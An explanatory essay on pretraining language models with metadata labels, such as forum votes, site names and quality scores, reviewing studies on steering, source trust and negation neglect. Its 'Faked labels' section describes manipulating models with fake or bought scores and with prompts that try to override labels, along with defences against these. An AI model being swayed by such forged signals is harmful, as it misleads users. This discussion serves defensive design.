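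They would then give every model the same post-training and repeat the tests. They would need several runs of each version, because chance alone can shift a model's answers. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 GPU hours for each full run, but they got most of the benefit of their good examples by adding them only in the last 10% of base-model training. A team could therefore start from one existing model and vary only that last stage. The model would have to be large enough to know something about the subjects, or finding no difference would mean very little.

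## Showing the model the record as a label

A developer could keep every post at its natural frequency and label it with its votes, author reputation and moderation history, instead of weighting it by votes. The model then learns to distinguish high-scored text from low-scored text. Researchers call this metadata conditioning.

The table shows three ways to present the most popular answer about the slow drain, which has 30 points.

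| Form | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Plain | Pour in baking soda, then vinegar. |
| Weighted by score | The same text, ten times as often as an answer with 3 points |
| Labelled | Forum: home repair. Score: 30. Removed: no. Pour in baking soda, then vinegar. |

Labels add little to the length of the training text. Posts in Dolma's Reddit portion average about 240 tokens, so a ten-token label would lengthen the text by about 4%. Developers often leave the label out of the loss, so the model is trained to use it as context but not to predict it.

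The idea dates back to at least 2019, when *CTRL* described a language model whose text always began with a code, sometimes one naming a subreddit. Each training text for *Step 3.5 Flash*, a large production model, began with a line giving its type, language, domain and source, but not its votes.

### When the label is missing

Someone who asks a chatbot about a drain won't type a forum name and a score first. A model trained with labels then has to guess what kind of text it is in. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain this with the example of a corpus made of Wikipedia and Reddit. If *c* is the text so far, *x* the next token and *f* the label, a model without the label predicts

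$$p(x\mid c)=\sum_f p(x\mid c,f)\,p(f\mid c)$$

A few sentences that sound like Reddit can raise the model's estimate that it is reading Reddit, and it will continue accordingly.

Votes would work the same way. Suppose 70% of high-scored answers about slow drains recommend baking soda, and 20% of low-scored ones do. If the question makes the two labels equally likely, the model recommends baking soda 45% of the time. If the user writes like a popular commenter and the probability of the "high" label rises to 80%, the model recommends it 60% of the time.

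Without a label, then, the model gives roughly the answers it would have given after training on plain text. If the developer does supply the label "high", Bayes' rule gives the probability of a whole post *y* as

$$p(y\mid\text{high})=p(y)\,\frac{P(\text{high}\mid y)}{P(\text{high})}$$

Asking the model for high-scored text works like a sampling weight, with each post weighted by its chance of a high score. If the model has learned the statistics perfectly, this is equivalent to having trained it on high-scored text. But the developer can choose which scores to ask for after training, and can choose differently for each question.

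### Site names

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested a method called MeCo in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. MeCo puts the name of the source website at the start of each document for the first 90% of training, then omits it for the last 10% so that the model learns to work without it.

The table shows average scores on ten tests for models with 1.6 billion parameters. Unless otherwise noted in the table, each model was trained on 160 billion tokens of DCLM's filtered web text. The models received no site name during the tests.

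| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| No labels | 55.7 |
| No labels, 240 billion tokens | 56.7 |
| No labels, stricter filtering with DCLM's classifier | 56.0 |
| Site name throughout | 50.3 |
| Site name on 90% of documents, mixed with 10% unlabelled | 56.4 |
| Site name for 90% of training, then none (MeCo) | 56.7 |
| MeCo with a random string for each site | 56.7 |
| MeCo with only the ending of the address, such as "org" | 56.2 |

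MeCo matched another model while training on a third less text. The model that always saw the label scored more than 5 points below the one that never saw a label.

The saving is based on a one-point difference, and the team ran each setting only once, though it argues that chance variation should be small. Results varied across individual tests, with scores rising 5.2 points on a set of elementary science questions and falling 1.6 points on a test of social common sense. MeCo also didn't improve the model's predictions of unseen text.

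The random strings worked as well as real names, so the benefit seems to come from showing the model which documents belong together. A vote score does this badly, because a joke about landlords and a careful answer about tax could both have 410 points and get the same label despite having little else in common. A subreddit's name is much closer to what Gao's team tested.

Real site names can also be used to steer the trained model, though. On a common-sense test without worked examples, the model scored 54.7. Putting the name of Fact Monster, a trivia site, before the questions raised the score to 60.9, while the name of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6. The model had learned what text from each site is like, and the names still affected its answers after the last stage of training, which used no labels.

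### Quality scores and topics

A vote count is more like a quality score than a site name, and quality scores have had mixed results as labels. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They tried three labels: the page's full address, a quality score from a classifier, and the page's topic and format. They left the label blank on a random tenth of the text.

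Only the address helped. A model trained with it needed 60 billion tokens to match the average test score of one trained without labels on 100 billion. When the quality score was added to the address, the model did slightly worse than one with no labels. The researchers also tried MeCo and found no gain, possibly because they used different data and tests.

The quality scores may have been too coarse. The classifier rated pages from 0 to 5, but the dataset kept only pages that rounded to 3 or more, so the label could take just three values. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment six months later with finer labels. The scores ran from 25 to 50, and a language model wrote free-form descriptions of each page's topic and format instead of choosing from 576 combinations. The table shows the average on nine tests. The results above 46.7 are averages over three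 runs.

| Label before the text | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full address | 47.7 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score, two digits | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3 |
| Five symbols, the same on every document | 47.1 |

The finer score helped, and on the learning curves it saved as much text as the address did. That is encouraging for votes, which have many levels. But the five symbols in the last row, which carried no information about the document, produced two thirds of the gain from the two-digit score. The model seems to have used their positions to infer the document's quality. The content of the quality score may therefore account for only 0.2 of a point, with the rest of the gain coming from the presence of extra symbols.

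Combining the address with the two-digit score sped up early learning but made no difference by the end. If each comment is already labeled with its subreddit, adding votes probably won't speed up learning much more.

The researchers also tried putting the label after the text, so that the model had to predict it. Quality scores worked better here as three levels (47.1) than as two digits (46.8). The model trained on two digits became very good at predicting them but apparently learned other things less well. Vote counts would be a worse target, because they depend so much on when and where the comment appeared.

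### Short questions

The gain from web addresses appeared when the prompt included five worked examples. Without them, the labelled model averaged 46.9 and the unlabelled one 46.7. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) had already given an explanation, based on artificial languages.

They generated sentences by making five choices in turn, each between two sets of grammar rules, which gives 32 possible grammars. A label revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices. They blanked out the labels on half of the training sentences. They then gave each model the start of a sentence, with no label, and checked whether it could finish the sentence grammatically. The table gives the percentage of correct sentences by the length of the opening.

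| Choices revealed in training | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 83 | 82 | 83 |
| One | 80 | 82 | 88 | 86 |
| Three | 7 | 88 | 88 | 86 |
| All five | 0 | 74 | 83 | 82 |

With a five-token opening, the most heavily labelled model never produced a correct sentence. It had relied on the label to identify the grammar and so hadn't learned to identify it from a few words. In Castillo's formula, the model estimated *p*(*x* | *c*, *f*) well but *p*(*f* | *c*) poorly. With longer openings it could identify the grammar, and models with partial labels did slightly better than the unlabelled one.

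Many questions to chatbots are short, so any harm from labels on short prompts would matter. A score of 30 gives a model far less information about a comment than a label identifying one grammar in 32 gives about the coming text. Vote labels are therefore probably closer to the row where the label revealed one choice, which did no clear harm at five tokens. A detailed label that combined the subreddit, author level, score and date would be riskier.

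Supplying the label at inference avoids the problem. *MAPLE* (2026) studied labels for region and source, and found that models predicted regional text best when they had the labels both in training and at inference.

### Labels for good and bad sentences

The best comparison between labelling and weighting comes from an older experiment on unwanted text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to rate each sentence of the training text for toxicity. They put a "good" marker before sentences rated below a toxicity threshold and a different marker before the rest. They trained models on all of the text, then had them generate text following the "good" marker. The models had only 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens.

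Text from an ordinary model had an average toxicity of 0.0141, on a scale where 1 means certainly toxic. Text generated with the "good" marker averaged 0.0011, about a thirteenth as much. The study also tested dropping the worst documents and weighting each sentence's loss by its rating, using the same exponential rule that QuRating uses for sampling. It repeated the comparison for leaks of personal information and for untidy Python code. Labelling produced less of the unwanted material than weighting did in all three tasks. The only method that did better than labelling was filtering, and only on the Python task. The labelled models were also roughly as capable as ordinary ones.

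Labelling may have done well because the model still trained on the bad sentences, and so learned what insults are and which marker they follow. Filtering removes those sentences from the training data.

This result has two limits when applied to votes. The classifier that chose the labels also graded the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to produce whatever the labels reward, which for vote labels would be popularity. Korbak and colleagues also found that labels worked substantially better on single sentences than on whole documents, and a vote applies to a whole post. The accepted answer about the dripping tap would have a high label on both its sound repair and its wrong explanation.

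Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), mentions later work that got good results on toxicity by marking only a fraction of the pretraining text. Castillo's team has taken the idea furthest, training a 3-billion-parameter model with 844 labels for features of the coming passage, extracted from another model's internal activity. When nobody sets the labels, the model predicts them itself.

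### Stars and scores as labels

No published study appears to have used forum scores as labels in pretraining. The closest example is *StarCoder* (2023), which trained a code model on a trillion tokens and sometimes put a project's GitHub star count before its files. To keep the model from fixing on exact numbers, it grouped the counts into five bands: none, up to 10, up to 100, up to 1,000, and more. It included the stars, project name and file name independently, each with a one-in-five chance, so about half of the files had none of the three.

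This design is sensible, but it didn't test the effect of stars, because there was no matching model without them. The list of special markers in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) still includes one for the project's name but has none for stars.

*Trajectory-Conditioned SFT for writing Reddit Posts really well* describes a blogger's small-scale test with real Reddit scores. The blogger further trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model on Reddit posts that each began with a subreddit and a score, then asked it for posts about a headache at scores of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The post at 100 ended with an update from the emergency room. A post promoting a health app, requested at a score of 10, ended by thanking readers for comments it had not received.

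These are single samples with no test of accuracy, but the invented updates point to a real difficulty. People add a thank-you after a post has scored well, so the thank-you is a result of the score, not a cause. Sites record the score and the final text together, so a model trained on the pair has no information about which came first.

A builder also has to choose how to express the score. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022), which used Reddit votes as a reward, recorded only whether a comment's votes were positive or negative, because counts differ so much between subreddits. *KARMA* (2026), a similar project, counts a comment as a success if it scores at least 40% as much as the comment it answers. Both labels have two values, and Fan's results suggest that this is too few to speed up pretraining. A percentile within the subreddit, in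 steps of five, would give 20 levels and remain comparable between forums, whereas finer steps would mostly reflect luck.

Researchers could test whether such labels work by adding two versions to the experiment proposed for weights. One would show the model each post's real percentile, and the other would shuffle the percentiles among similar posts. Without the shuffled version, researchers might attribute a gain to the votes when five meaningless symbols could have produced the same gain.

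### Learning which source to believe

If posts with one label keep turning out to be right, a model might learn to treat new posts with that label as true. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*.

Each definition consisted of a tag, a meaningless alias such as "xyz", and the name of the famous person it stood for, such as Cleopatra. The two tags were random six-character strings, so the model hadn't learned a meaning for either beforehand.

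In the first stage, the model trained on definitions and, as separate documents, on questions and answers about the aliases. The answers agreed with every definition that carried the first tag and with none that carried the second. For example, if the first tag introduced "xyz Cleopatra", the answer to what xyz did was "Queen". The model could learn which tag was reliable only by connecting the definitions with the answers in other documents.

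In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. The researchers then asked it about those aliases. Its answers matched a definition more often when that definition had carried the reliable tag. The model had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference was in how much it used them. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

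The effect was small and first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters. It grew as the tags became more reliable and disappeared when each tag was right half the time. It also weakened when the model averaged over more examples at each training step. The simple account doesn't explain why, when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a third tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to rely on the reliable one, but the researchers have no firm explanation.

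A score would work like the reliable tag only if high-scored posts agreed with the rest of the corpus more often than low-scored posts do. In the Java sample, scores were unrelated to security, so on that subject a score would be like a tag that is right half the time. The model might learn something from the label on questions that readers can test.

Even then, the model would learn which posts agree with other text, and that text can be wrong. If the tip about baking soda is all over the web, a post that repeats it helps the model predict many other pages. Training would then push the model to treat that post as true and a high score beside it as a sign of reliability.

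### Warnings that don't register

In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) give strong reason to doubt that labels would let a model read a downvoted error and learn that it is an error. They invented six false claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and wrote documents that treated each one as true. They then added several sentences before and after the text warning that the story was false, and further trained a large Qwen model on the result.

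Before training, the model's answers endorsed the claims 2.5% of the time. Training on documents without warnings raised this to 92.4%, and training on documents with warnings raised it to 88.6%. When the researchers put the documents with warnings in the prompt instead, the rate was only 15.3%, so the model could interpret the warnings in the prompt even though it learned almost nothing from them in training.

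Other labels failed too. In a smaller Qwen model, belief in the claims still rose above 97% when the researchers marked them as fictional or as having a 3% probability of being true. A score of −12 is a weaker sign that a claim is false than any of these labels.

This experiment involved further training on one claim at a time, and pretraining may differ. Pretraining data would include labels on millions of posts, along with other text that supports some posts and contradicts others, as in the first stage of Krasheninnikov's experiment. Mayne and colleagues suspect that models have been trained on too few documents with such warnings to learn what the warnings imply. A small test of that idea gave mixed results.

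Adding the correct facts to the warnings did help, lowering belief to 39.9%. When the documents denied the claim in the same sentence that stated it, belief in the two claims tested was 0% and 7%. For forum data, this suggests that a comment explaining why the certificate code is dangerous is more useful than the downvotes on the code. A builder could keep such comments with the answers they correct, or have a language model rewrite the answer to include the correction.

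### Faked labels

If a label is ordinary text, anyone can type one. A marketer could begin a web page with "Score: 4,812", or a user could put it in a prompt.

Claims about a source's record can mislead models even without any training on labels. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports on multiple-choice questions in which a source named in the prompt favoured a wrong option. The source misled a Gemma model in 1.3% of cases when the prompt described it as right 20% of the time, and in 58.6% when the prompt described it as right 90% of the time. For a Claude model, the rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed their answers slightly more in response to a source's popularity than to its reliability, though both correlations were tiny (0.07 and 0.03). A model trained to rely on scores would presumably be easier to mislead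 with a false score.

The usual defence is a reserved symbol that the software never accepts from users or web pages. Castillo and colleagues go further by feeding labels into a separate part of the model, which ordinary text can't alter. Prompts written to override the labels worked less well on their model than attempts to override instructions did on comparable models.

Neither defence detects bought votes, because the resulting label is genuine. If the drain cleaner's maker buys 20 upvotes, the answer's label changes from 3 to 23. But the model still trains on the answer once, whereas weighting by score would repeat it nearly eight times as often as before. The purchase matters only if the model has learned to rely more on high-scored posts or the developer asks for them.

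### Keeping minority text

A labelled corpus keeps every comment that opposes the tram line, so opponents supply 30% of the training text instead of the under 1% that a vote threshold could leave. The model can learn their arguments and also the fact that the forum dislikes those arguments, which is sometimes useful.

The gain disappears if the developer then runs the model with the label "3 points or more". By Bayes' rule, opponents' share of what it writes drops back to under 1%, exactly as if the threshold had been applied in training. A developer can even go beyond that. In the guided sampling that Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi describe, the model picks each token in proportion to

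$$p(x\mid c)\left(\frac{p(x\mid c,f)}{p(x\mid c)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

The label has no effect when *γ* is 0 and its ordinary effect when *γ* is 1. The researchers used 1.5, which exaggerates whatever distinguishes the labelled text from other text. Given a label for high scores, the model would write comments more typical of popular opinion than real high-scoring comments are.

The developer therefore needs to decide separately which labels to train on and which to ask for when the model is used. If the model is trained on scores but the score is left blank in use, it can still draw on the opponents' arguments. Where the chatbot needs a label, one based on experts' accuracy checks or on approval from both camps would suit a factual question better than one based on upvotes.
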